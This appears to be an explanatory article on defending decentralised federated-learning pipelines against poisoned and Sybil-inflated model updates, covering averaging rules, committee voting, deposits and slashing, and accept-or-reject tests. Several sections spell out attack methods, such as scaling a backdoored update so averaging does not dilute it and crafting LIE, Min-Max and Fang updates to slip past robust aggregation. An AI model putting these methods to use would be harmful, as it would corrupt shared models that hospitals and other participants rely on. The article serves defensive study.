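# Reputation-weighted voting as a defence against poisoned and Sybil-inflated model updates

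## What is a decentralised model-update pipeline, and how can it be attacked?

In a decentralised model-update pipeline, many participants train one machine-learning model together and decide which changes to accept without a central server. Each participant trains the current model on its own data or hardware and proposes the result, and other participants test it and vote on whether to adopt it. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient records could use such a pipeline, as could strangers who lend spare computing power to a common project. Any participant may be careless or hostile, so several designs use reputation-weighted voting, which gives more voting power to participants with a good record.

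### Federated learning and its averaging rule

These pipelines grew out of federated learning, a method from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models such as next-word predictors on what people type on their phones, without copying the text to a data centre. The phones, or clients, do the training, and a server coordinates them in rounds:

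1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends back its new parameters, or equivalently the difference between them and the model it received. This difference is the model update. The raw data stays on the device.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

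The averaging rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total across the $K$ participating clients. Google has used federated learning for its Android keyboard, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it for drug discovery, according to Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*.

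The formula uses whatever $n_k$ each client declares. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the smallest client instead declares 9,100 examples, its weight rises to 0.91, and no one can prove the figure false without seeing its data. In *PoCQ*, a design for serverless training among hospitals, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) criticise an earlier blockchain system for scoring clients partly by declared dataset size and number of training passes, which other participants can hardly check.

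Honest sizes would not make the average safe either. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average tolerates a single Byzantine participant, the term in distributed computing for one that may behave in any way at all, through fault or malice. The proof takes one line. If the attacker wants the average to equal $U$, and its own weight is $\lambda_n$, it sends

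$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i$$

and the honest vectors $V_i$ cancel. With three equal weights and honest updates of 1 and 2, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −18. Hitting the target exactly requires knowledge of the other updates, but an attacker who only wants to wreck the model can simply send something enormous. McMahan and colleagues set corrupted updates aside as beyond the scope of their work, and they accepted that clients must place some trust in the server.

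### Taking the server away

In federated learning, the server chooses the participants, holds the authoritative copy of the model and averages the participants' updates. It is also the natural place to check for bad updates. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, call the server a single point of failure, since whoever compromises it can send every client a bad model. Competing firms, or institutions under different legal regimes, may also have no party they all trust to run the server. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* that without a server, the network has to determine which peers to train with, how to combine their updates and which version of the model is currently accepted, known as the incumbent.

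A blockchain, a ledger that many machines hold in common, can take over part of this work. Each block of records contains a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the previous block, so changing an old record breaks every later link. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that execute automatically when preset conditions hold and can move tokens between participants. Dong and colleagues use these features in a design where clients deposit tokens, their stake, before they propose updates or vote. If the majority votes to accept the combined update, the contract refunds the proposers and pays the accepting voters out of the deposits of those who voted against. If the majority rejects it, the proposers and the accepting voters lose their deposits, a penalty known as slashing.

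None of these mechanisms can distinguish a good update from a bad one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain cannot guarantee the quality of what clients upload, and their contract pays voters for voting with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. In *FIDELIS*, Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) find the same gap in older systems such as DeepChain and BLADE-FL, which spread the server's role across the network and penalise misbehaviour but specify no algorithm for detecting a poisoned update.

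Even agreement on what the ledger contains can fail if too many voters are faulty. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a classical voting protocol for reaching this agreement, is safe only while fewer than one third of the voters are faulty. With ten voters, three of them faulty, the protocol cannot wait for more than seven votes, because the faulty three may never reply. Seven is therefore the quorum, the number of votes that a decision needs. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. An honest voter does not back two conflicting records, so two such records cannot both reach a quorum. With four faulty voters, the protocol can wait for only six votes. Two groups of six may share just two members, both faulty, so different parts of the network can adopt different histories. Below the limit, the voters agree on one record, but it may still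 be the record of a bad decision. The arithmetic also assumes that every voter is a separate party, which may not hold in an open network.

### What an attacker can do

An attacker who controls a client can poison its training data, usually by flipping labels. For example, the attacker marks spam as legitimate mail, or husky photographs as beagles, before training as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly instead of training. Model poisoning can reproduce any data-poisoning attack, because the attacker can compute the update that the bad data would produce and send it, but data poisoning can't reproduce every model-poisoning attack. Model poisoning is also much more powerful. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) simulated a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Model poisoning reached 50 per cent success on the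 attacker's chosen sentences with 8 compromised participants, while data poisoning alone needed 400.

Some attackers want the model to fail everywhere, while others want to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on inputs containing a trigger and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the trigger could be a feature of the scene, such as a racing stripe that made a classifier label cars as birds while it got other pictures right. The attacker trains a model that does the ordinary job well and contains the backdoor, then scales up its update so that averaging does not dilute it. One attacker in one round was enough to plant the backdoor with 100 per cent success. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers this one-shot replacement less realistic in practice than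 a slower attack, in which malicious clients send mildly backdoored updates over many rounds. A lone client's backdoor may then fade as later training overwrites it.

Researchers disagree about which goal is more dangerous. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, consider indiscriminate damage the greater threat because it can cripple the model completely. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, find it uninteresting because the operator will notice the collapse in accuracy and start blocking participants. Baruch and colleagues have the better argument for a network that admits updates on measured accuracy, because the measurement reveals a collapse but not a backdoor.

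Voting also lets validators, the participants who test updates and vote on them, attack the pipeline. A validator can approve an update it knows to be poisoned or reject one it has no evidence against. Validators can also collude to vote down good updates and ruin a rival's record, which is called bad-mouthing. A free-rider submits random weights, its own old update or a copy of a neighbour's to collect the shared model and any pay, without trying to damage the model. The ledger exposes an exact copy because it has the same hash as the original, but adding a little noise changes the hash. Finally, one operator can run many clients or validators under separate names, called Sybil identities, which multiply the effect of whatever else the attacker does.

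Later experiments mostly draw on five standard attacks:

- **Gaussian noise:** the client adds random numbers from a bell curve to every parameter of its update.
- **Sign flipping:** the client multiplies its update by −1, which reverses its direction and leaves its size unchanged.
- **A Little Is Enough (LIE):** the attacker's clients all send the honest average, shifted in every parameter by a multiple of the honest spread small enough to pass as normal variation.
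- **Min-Max:** the attacker moves its update as far from the honest average as it can while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- **Fang:** the attacker pushes the shared model against the direction in which honest updates would have moved it, as hard as the averaging rule it expects to face will let through.

A size check catches heavy noise but misses sign flipping, so a defence also needs to check direction. LIE is designed to evade both checks. Baruch and colleagues consider a case with 24 corrupted workers out of 50. To control the median of a parameter, the attacker needs 26 values at or beyond the forged one, so two honest workers must happen to lie further out. About 4 per cent of a bell curve, or two workers in 50, lies more than 1.75 standard deviations to one side of the mean, so the attacker can shift the forged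 value by that much. In their experiments, corrupting 20 per cent of workers degraded an image classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent.

These attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. An attacker using LIE can estimate the average and spread of honest updates from its own clients, provided all clients have similar data. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) report in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that updates crafted against one averaging rule sometimes damage others too, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found no noticeable effect when the attacker did not know the rule. Abed and colleagues test LIE, Min-Max and Fang attackers that can see every honest update of the round. No participant in their protocol would have this access, so these tests are harsher than the protocol's real conditions.

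### Robust averaging and why it fits badly here

The best-known defences replace the average with a statistic that a minority of clients cannot shift far. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each of $n$ updates by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the assumed maximum number of attackers, and adopts the update with the lowest score. It requires $2f+2<n$. Trimmed mean and median, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses, treat each parameter separately. If five clients propose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the plain mean is 22, but the median is 3, and so is the mean after dropping the highest and lowest values. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset, fewer than 100 examples in some tests, and weights each client by how closely the direction of its update matches the server's. It ignores updates that point the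 opposite way and rescales the rest to the length of the server's update. Because the server has its own reference, Cao and colleagues could still train accurate models with 40 to 60 per cent of clients malicious. All four rules assume that one party holds every update of the round, but a serverless network has no such party. Krum and trimmed mean also need an upper bound on the number of attackers, which nobody knows when anyone can create many identities, and FLTrust needs a clean dataset and someone whom everyone trusts to keep it.

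A public ledger could show every update to every node, but each node would have to download them all and repeat the calculation, which for Krum grows with the square of the number of clients. Full visibility would also give LIE, Min-Max and Fang attackers the knowledge they want. These rules also keep no record of who sent what, so an attacker whom the median suppresses in one round is treated like any other client in the next. Research on the rules continues, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several selected updates, is robust.

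### Honest clients that look abnormal

The proofs behind Krum and similar aggregation rules assume that honest clients draw their data independently from the same source, so that honest updates cluster. Such data is called independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients seldom meet this condition. McMahan and colleagues made non-IID data a defining feature of federated learning, since the data on one person's phone does not represent everyone's data.

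Suppose five clients are training a model to read handwritten digits. Four have a mix of all ten digits. The fifth has only sevens, because it scans forms from an office where the entry is always seven. One of the model's parameters controls how readily it answers "seven". The four mixed clients propose changes of −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 to this parameter, and the fifth proposes 2.0, since "seven" is always the right answer in its data. Trimmed mean discards the 2.0, the median is 0.1, and Krum selects an update closer to the others. Tested alone, the fifth client's model misreads other digits as sevens. Yet the client is honest, and its data may contain more information about how people write sevens than the other four clients' data combined. An attacker who relabelled its whole dataset as sevens would push the parameter in the same direction.

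Abed and colleagues measured the accuracy lost this way on colon-tissue images in nine classes, with 20 simulated nodes. When the mix of classes varied between nodes, and with no attacker present, Krum reached 45.5 per cent accuracy against 77.6 for plain averaging. When the nodes held similar mixes, Krum reached 69.5 per cent. Trimmed mean and median stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of plain averaging in both cases, so Krum's loss comes mainly from using only one client's update each round.

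A false rejection occurs when the test or the vote keeps out an honest update, and the network loses whatever the model could have learned from that client's data. Systems that expel participants can do more lasting harm. Over five attack runs on the uneven data, each with 16 honest nodes, two earlier blockchain frameworks excluded honest nodes in 25 and 42 of 80 cases. PoCQ did so in 4, but it also excluded fewer attackers, 8 of 20 compared with 12 for each of the other two. PoCQ's designers produced these figures themselves, on a single dataset, though they ran the rival frameworks at the most lenient settings under which those systems still learned.

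### Three decisions

Every design without a central server has to decide which updates to test, what counts as passing, and whose votes count and for how much. Having every node check every update is thorough, but the computation grows with each client that joins. A test strict enough to reject updates from an attacker who flips labels may also reject those from an honest client with unusual data. Giving each identity one vote favours whoever registers the most identities, while weighting votes by past conduct favours attackers who behave well until an important vote.

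## How does a committee or a blockchain accept or reject an update?

Most designs without a central server leave the decision to a small group of validators. Each validator tests what the clients propose, the network counts the votes, and the result goes onto a ledger. The designs differ mainly in how they choose the validators, what the validators vote on, and who loses tokens or standing after a rejection.

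### One round, step by step

Few systems follow every step below in exactly this form, but most rounds run in roughly this order:

1. Training: each client trains the incumbent on its own data, as in ordinary federated learning.
2. Submission: the client signs its update and sends it out. In PoCQ, the hospital design from Abed and colleagues, each client first publishes only a hash of its update and the size of its change to each layer of the model. It reveals the update itself after the ledger has closed the list. By then no client can tailor an attack to what the others have sent.
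3. Choice of validators: the network picks them by lot, by stake or by their scores in the previous round. Several designs derive the draw from the hash of the previous block, so anyone can check it. The participant who assembles that block could still try several versions, with slightly different timestamps for example, and publish the one with the most convenient draw.
4. Testing: a validator usually runs the proposed model on its own private data and measures the accuracy. PoCQ validators instead compare the size and direction of each update with those of the other updates they hold.
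5. Voting: each validator publishes a signed vote or score. The network then applies a rule such as a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or the median score.
6. Averaging: the committee, a smart contract or every node for itself combines the accepted updates into the next model.
7. Recording: one participant packs the votes and the result into a block, and the others check it and add it to their copies of the ledger. In the version of PBFT that *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes, the leader must show that the proposed update comes from genuine training, the voters validate it, and a last exchange of messages makes the block final.
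8. Payment: a smart contract pays clients and validators, and in some systems it takes deposits from the losing side.

Storage limits what goes into the block. Dong and colleagues store the updates themselves on the blockchain, which takes about 29 MB for 50 clients even with their tiny loan model. PoCQ's blocks contain only hashes, votes and a few measurements per update, and nodes send the updates directly to each other.

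### From mining to committees

*Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning* (2018) proposes BlockFL, an early design that borrows proof of work from Bitcoin. Devices send their updates to miners, the computers that maintain the blockchain. The miners exchange and check the updates, then race to solve a puzzle whose only purpose is to consume computing power. The winner writes the updates into a new block, which the devices download. The race means that rewriting the blockchain takes a lot of computing power, but the fastest miner wins whether or not it is honest, and every round of training has to wait for the race to finish.

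*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the mining race with a committee whose members sit out training for that round. Each member tests every submitted update on its own data and reports the accuracy, and the median report becomes the update's score. If three honest members measure 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35 for a poisoned update and two accomplices report 0.95 and 0.99, the accomplices raise the median only from 0.33 to 0.35. The committee averages the updates that qualify, and the clients with the best scores form the next committee.

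Li and colleagues simulated 900 devices that learned to read handwritten characters. Without attackers, their committee system reached 89.3 to 90.0 per cent accuracy, against 90.0 to 90.4 for ordinary federated learning. In the attack test, hostile devices added Gaussian noise to their updates, and hostile committee members gave those updates scores of 90 to 100 per cent. The committee system withstood a much larger share of hostile devices than plain averaging or the median did. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) reports the result as 90 per cent accuracy with half the nodes malicious.

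In Chen and colleagues' system, VBFL, 20 devices rotate through three roles. In each round, 12 train, five validate and three, the miners, assemble candidate blocks. Each validator trains its own copy of the model for one pass and votes against any update that scores more than 8 percentage points below that copy. VBFL accepts an update if it has at least as many votes for as against, and it uses the block from the miner with the most accumulated rewards. With three hostile devices (15 per cent) sending noise, VBFL reached 87 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, 7.4 times that of undefended federated learning and roughly 10 points below its own accuracy without attackers. No hostile miner wrote the winning block in three runs of 100 rounds. When the same system used proof of work instead, hostile miners won six rounds in one run and ten in another.

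The experiment is a weaker test of hostile validators. Chen and colleagues had them reverse their votes and saw almost no change in accuracy. But a hostile majority among the five validators would have required all three hostile devices, leaving none to submit a poisoned update, so the experiment could not have shown a hostile majority accepting one. Chen and colleagues also chose the 8-point margin using logs that identified the hostile devices, and real validators do not have such logs.

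*Secure and Efficient Decentralized Federated Learning with Data Representation Protection* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2022) introduced BlockDFL. A stake-weighted draw picks eight aggregators and seven verifiers from its 50 participants, and the rest train. Each aggregator samples 15 updates, favouring clients with more stake, tests them on its own data and averages five from the better half. The verifiers compare the eight averages using Krum and vote on them one at a time until one gets more than two thirds of the votes. If none does, the network records an empty block and keeps the old model. Accuracy held up with as many as 40 per cent of participants hostile, while Qin and colleagues list limits of 10 to 30 per cent for the earlier systems LearningChain, BEMA and Biscotti. In these tests of BlockDFL, the attackers flipped labels, such as 1s to 7s, and all participants held similar data.

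*Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (Zhang, Hua and Qian, 2023) describes BDFL, a design with no shared model, in which clients send whole models to their neighbours. A client rejects neighbours with poor reputations and can ask a committee of auditors to test the remaining models on a public validation set. At least two thirds of the auditors must sign each result, and an auditor who is wrong too often loses its deposit. When 30 of 100 simulated clients were hostile, accuracy fell by 0.73 points on handwritten digits and 2.49 on small photographs, compared with 10.28 and 19.20 without the reputation system. Clients contribute the samples for the public validation set, but Abed and colleagues point out that a group of hospitals cannot assume it will have such a set.

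These attacker shares all come from the designers' own simulations on small image sets. Abed and colleagues later reran VBFL with four attackers among 20 nodes. On uneven data, its accuracy averaged 76.1 per cent over five attacks and one run without attackers, compared with 76.8 for PoCQ and 74.9 for undefended averaging. VBFL's advantage over undefended averaging came mostly from the sign-flipping attack, which reduced the latter's accuracy to 67.9 per cent. On evenly spread data, VBFL also rejected about a third of the honest updates. The comparison did not include BlockDFL or BDFL.

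### What the validators vote on

Li and colleagues' committee, VBFL and PoCQ judge each update separately, so a rejection identifies the client responsible and the network can keep everyone else's work. With $P$ clients training and $Q$ committee members, a round needs $P \times Q$ tests, compared with $(P+Q)^2$ if every participant checked every other. For 72 clients and 18 members, that is 1,296 tests instead of 8,100. Retraining makes each test slower. Abed and colleagues timed VBFL's validation at 1.53 seconds per validator per round, when local training took about 3.6 seconds, while PoCQ's comparison took 0.125 seconds. Judging updates separately also puts a client like the form-scanning office that sees only sevens at a disadvantage, because its update looks bad alone even if the average would benefit from it.

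In Dong and colleagues' system, voters judge the combined update. Each voter runs one test, however many clients contributed, and the test measures the model that the network would use. But a failed test does not show who caused the failure, so the contract takes the deposits of all the proposers, including honest ones. In their experiments, five of 50 clients propose in each round. If 20 of the 50 are hostile, an honest proposer shares its round with at least one attacker 89 per cent of the time. With five hostile clients, the figure is 36 per cent. Many of these rounds still pass because averaging dilutes the poison, but dilution also lets mild poison through when the damage is within the voters' tolerance.

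BlockDFL combines the two approaches. Its aggregators test updates individually, and its verifiers then choose among eight averages, so one bad average need not ruin the whole round. But nobody votes on the aggregators' tests, so a hostile aggregator can average the worst updates it finds, as it does in Qin and colleagues' experiments. The verifiers then have to reject the resulting average.

A network can also vote on a complete replacement model, which one participant trains and the validators compare with the current model. Because one participant is responsible for each candidate, no honest client suffers for a partner's misconduct. But each participant needs enough data and hardware to beat the current model alone, and if the network adopts one candidate at a time, the training spent on the others is wasted. Krum wastes training in the same way, which reduced its accuracy even without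 attackers. BDFL avoids some of this waste because clients average the approved models with their own, but the network then has no single current model.

### How often attackers capture a committee

A vote protects the model only while honest validators hold the majority. If each of $m$ seats goes to a hostile participant with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of a hostile majority is

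$$P = \sum_{k > m/2} \binom{m}{k} q^k (1-q)^{m-k}$$

If 20 per cent of participants are attackers, a randomly drawn committee of five has a 5.8 per cent chance of a hostile majority (5.12 per cent for three attackers, 0.64 for four and 0.03 for five). If a new committee is drawn each round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a hostile majority is $0.942^{100}$, or about 0.3 per cent.

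| Committee size | Captured in one round, 20% attackers | Captured at least once in 100 rounds, 20% attackers | Captured in one round, 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 99.7% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 96.6% | 29.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 69.0% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 9.2% | 17.4% |
| 41 | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 9.7% |

Adding committee members works very well when 20 per cent of participants are attackers but poorly when 40 per cent are, and each extra member must test every update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with one attacker in one round, so one captured round can be enough to do harm. Li and colleagues note that the network can return to an earlier model stored on the ledger, but somebody first has to notice the damage.

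Li and colleagues did a similar calculation for a network of 1,000 and found that the risk becomes noticeable only when attackers exceed half of all participants. That conclusion depends on large committees. Their attack test had 18 committee seats among 90 active devices, and with 40 per cent attackers, a random draw of that size produces a hostile majority about 11 per cent of the time. They also argue that election by score keeps attackers out for good once the first committee has an honest majority, because its members will give poisoned updates low scores. But attackers can submit good updates until they hold most of the seats, then elect their accomplices by giving them top scores, so winning a majority once may give them permanent control.

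A two-thirds quorum makes capture rarer but deadlock more common. BlockDFL needs five of its seven verifiers to agree. With 20 per cent attackers and a random draw, attackers fill five seats in only 0.5 per cent of rounds, but they fill at least three, enough to block any decision, in 15 per cent. With 40 per cent attackers, honest verifiers hold at least five seats in 42 per cent of rounds, attackers do in 10 per cent, and neither side does in 48 per cent. Qin and colleagues use the gap between honest and hostile majorities to explain how BlockDFL can withstand attackers who make up more than a third of participants. Verifiers on the winning side earn stake, which raises their chance of a seat in later rounds, and honest majorities win more often. In their records, the attackers' share of stake fell over time, though it rose temporarily after successful attacks when attackers made up 30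 or 40 per cent of participants.

PBFT's one-third limit applies to the seats on the committee, whatever the share of attackers in the network. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) calculates that a seven-member committee tolerates two hostile members and recommends 20 to 100 members for real use. If 20 per cent of the network is hostile, a randomly chosen committee exceeds the limit in about 15 per cent of draws with seven members, 9 per cent with 20 and less than 0.1 per cent with 100. *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) reports that its committee filtered out all harmful updates when 47 per cent of 36 nodes were hostile, even though hostile members voted for the worst updates. At that share, a random committee of five would have a hostile majority in 44 per cent of draws, so a majority vote of randomly chosen members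 cannot by itself explain the result.

*DICE* (2026) also saves work by calling a committee only when validators disagree, drawing a new random committee to settle each dispute. Hostile validators could then provoke one committee election after another, so the design caps the number of elections for each piece of work. Beyond the cap, the task pauses, the network keeps the model from the start of the round, and the client who ordered the model decides whether to recruit new validators. Attackers can still stop the work this way, but without damaging the model.

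### Deposits, rewards and slashing

Dong and colleagues try to make dishonesty costly rather than rely on chance. Each client starts with 64 tokens and deposits a fixed amount for each proposal or vote. Voters run the combined model on private test data and accept it if it scores within 5 per cent of the previous round's result. A tied vote counts as a rejection.

The contract then settles with voters and proposers separately. If 45 voters each deposit 8 tokens and the vote is 30 to 15, the 15 on the losing side forfeit their 120 tokens, which the other 30 split for a gain of 4 each. After a rejection, the proposers' deposits go into a pool, which the proposers of the next accepted round share. A client that cannot cover a deposit loses whatever it has left and must leave the system permanently.

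Dong and colleagues present a theorem that a rational attacker should never vote dishonestly under these rules. Let $r$ be the hostile share of the voters and $\gamma$ the deposit. If $r$ is below one half, each dishonest voter loses $\gamma$. If $r$ is above one half, the dishonest voters share the honest ones' deposits and gain $\frac{1-r}{r}\gamma$ each. They then calculate the expected return as

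$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

The integral treats every hostile share between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so a committee with 90 per cent attackers counts as much as one with 10 per cent. No method of choosing voters in the system produces that distribution. In the experiments, 45 of the 50 clients vote and at most 20 are hostile, so at least 25 voters are honest and a dishonest voter always loses its whole deposit. If all the hostile members of a random committee of five vote dishonestly, each loses on average 0.71 of a deposit when 20 per cent of the network is hostile and 0.21 when 40 per cent is. Each breaks even at 50 per cent and gains 0.14 at 60 per cent. Dishonest voting loses tokens while attackers are in the minority, but the figure of 0.31 doesn't apply to any of these cases.

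Colluding attackers can also avoid the loss. If they know who sits on the committee, they can vote dishonestly only when they have the majority, and honestly otherwise. Dong and colleagues say, without including a proof, that a colluding group would behave like a single attacker. Their calculation counts only tokens, so it leaves out whatever an attacker might gain from a ruined model.

The contract rewards voters who agree with the majority, so honest voters can lose their deposits to attackers. If three hostile members control a committee of five, the two honest voters lose their deposits and each attacker gains two thirds of a deposit. An honest voter whose test data differ from everyone else's can lose tokens in the same way even without an attack. A voter who skips the test and always accepts would do well, since most rounds in the simulation ended in acceptance.

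The theorem also doesn't cover patient attackers. Dong and colleagues consider clients who behave well to avoid removal and sabotage the training later, but classify them as effectively honest. Such clients collect rewards until they attack, and waiting to attack is the most obvious way to defeat a system that removes clients for past losses.

Dong and colleagues first tested dishonest voters with honest proposers. The attackers ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds, as simple arithmetic would predict. A client that starts with 64 tokens and makes the smallest deposit, 2 tokens, runs out after 32 losing votes, which take about 36 rounds because it votes in nine rounds out of ten.

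The attackers voted honestly in all the main experiments, on the reasoning that no rational attacker would vote dishonestly. The first task was to predict which borrowers would default, using records from the lender Lending Club spread evenly over 50 clients. Attackers trained on wrong labels while keeping their parameters close to the previous model's. The second task was to recognise ten diseases in chest X-rays, with data spread unevenly. The score for this task is the probability that the model ranks a random image with a disease above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

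| Hostile clients | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, with voting and deposits | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, with voting and deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, plain averaging scored 0.975 on loans and 0.695 on X-rays. The defence recovered most of the loss at 40 per cent on both tasks, while at 10 per cent there was little to recover. The loan figures are averages over the last 50 rounds, by which time most attackers had lost their tokens and left. The results show that 45 honest testers can recognise a bad average and that slashing then removes the clients behind it. The experiments do not show what happens when some testers lie, or when the committee is small enough for attackers to win a vote.

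Larger deposits removed hostile proposers faster, but they also removed honest proposers faster when many clients were hostile, because every proposer loses its deposit when a round is rejected. In the X-ray experiment the deposit was 32 tokens, so two rejected rounds were enough to empty a new client's account.

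## How can a system tell that a new model beats the current one?

Each vote depends on a noisy measurement, whatever deposits and quorums the system uses. A validator usually tests a model on a limited sample of data, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Voters in Dong and colleagues' system allow for this with a 5 per cent tolerance. A stricter network, which accepts only models that beat the current one, has to decide how large an improvement must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. It also has to keep submitters from choosing the data that validators test their models on.

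### Testing with and without a contribution

Researchers were judging training data by its effect on performance before federated learning existed. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to attack SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of everyday words. After training on it, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and keeps legitimate mail out of the inbox. When the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

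Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests each message before the spam filter learns from it. The operator trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. The operator repeats this five times with different samples and discards the message if the average harm is large. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between those figures caught every attack without discarding any ordinary spam. One message among 21 has a lot of influence, so some ordinary spam also did harm, and a rule that tolerated no harm would have discarded it too.

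RONI failed against a focused attack, which uses the words of one email that the victim has not yet received, such as a competitor's bid. The operator has no copy of that email to test on, so the damage does not affect the score. Backdoors get past accuracy tests for a similar reason.

Fang and colleagues applied RONI's idea to model updates. Their server holds 100 labelled validation examples and, for each client, builds the next shared model with and without that client's update. In error-rate based rejection, a client's impact is the error rate with its update minus the error rate without it. The server drops the $c$ clients with the largest impact, where $c$ is the maximum number of attackers it assumes. Loss function based rejection uses the loss instead, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer. The server then combines the remaining updates with Krum, trimmed mean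 or the median.

They tested both methods on handwritten digits, with 20 attackers among 100 clients. The table gives the final model's error rate. The attackers designed their updates to defeat Krum in the first row and trimmed mean in the other two.

| Averaging rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Attack, error-rate rejection | Attack, loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
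| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Loss-based rejection undid the attack on trimmed mean and the median but left Krum badly damaged. Error-rate rejection made the median perform worse than it did with no defence, and Fang and colleagues suspect that it removed honest clients. The loss probably worked better because the error rate on 100 examples can only move in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 often won't change any of the model's answers. Both methods also remove $c$ clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

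Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each update by how much it lowers the loss on a few examples, minus a penalty for its size:

$$\text{Score}(u, x) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ stands for the current parameters, $u$ for the proposed update, $\gamma$ for the step size, $f_r$ for the average loss on a small random sample, and $\rho$ for a small constant, which is 0.0005 in the main experiments. An update that lowers the loss by 0.010 and has a squared length of 4 scores 0.008. It ranks above an update that lowers the loss by 0.012 but has a squared length of 10, which scores 0.007.

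In Zeno, the server sorts the $m$ updates by score and averages the best $m-b$, where $b$ is at least the number of attackers. At least $m-b$ updates are honest, so a malicious update is included only if it outscores an honest one that is left out. Zeno therefore needs only one honest worker, unlike Krum or the median. In experiments with 20 workers and four test images per score, the model kept learning when attackers outnumbered honest workers. The server draws the test examples after all the updates have arrived, so nobody can tailor an update to them. But the server must be able to sample from the whole training distribution, which is not possible for a group of hospitals with private records. It also averages $m-b$ updates in every round, even if all of them make the model worse.

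### Three pass marks

None of these methods requires the new model to beat the old one. A network that compares each candidate with its incumbent can do so in several ways, and the most lenient is a tolerance. It accepts a candidate if

$$S_{\text{new}} \ge (1-e)\,S_{\text{old}}$$

where $S$ is a score such as accuracy and $e$ is the tolerated loss. Each accepted model becomes the reference for the next, so the losses compound. With $e = 0.05$, ten rounds in which the attacker uses the whole tolerance leave $0.95^{10}$, or 60 per cent, of the starting score. A model that began at 90 per cent accuracy would end at 54, and every voter would have applied the rule correctly. In practice, honest rounds in between would win some of the loss back.

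Tolerances exist because honest models sometimes score worse by chance. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If its successor is better by 0.2 points, a validator with fresh images can easily measure it as worse.

The simplest strict rule accepts any measured improvement. If a change has no effect and the validator tests each model once, the new model is equally likely to score higher or lower, so the change passes half the time. A submitter who tries five such changes will get at least one accepted 97 per cent of the time. A majority vote does not help, because if each of five validators is equally likely to vote either way, so is the majority.

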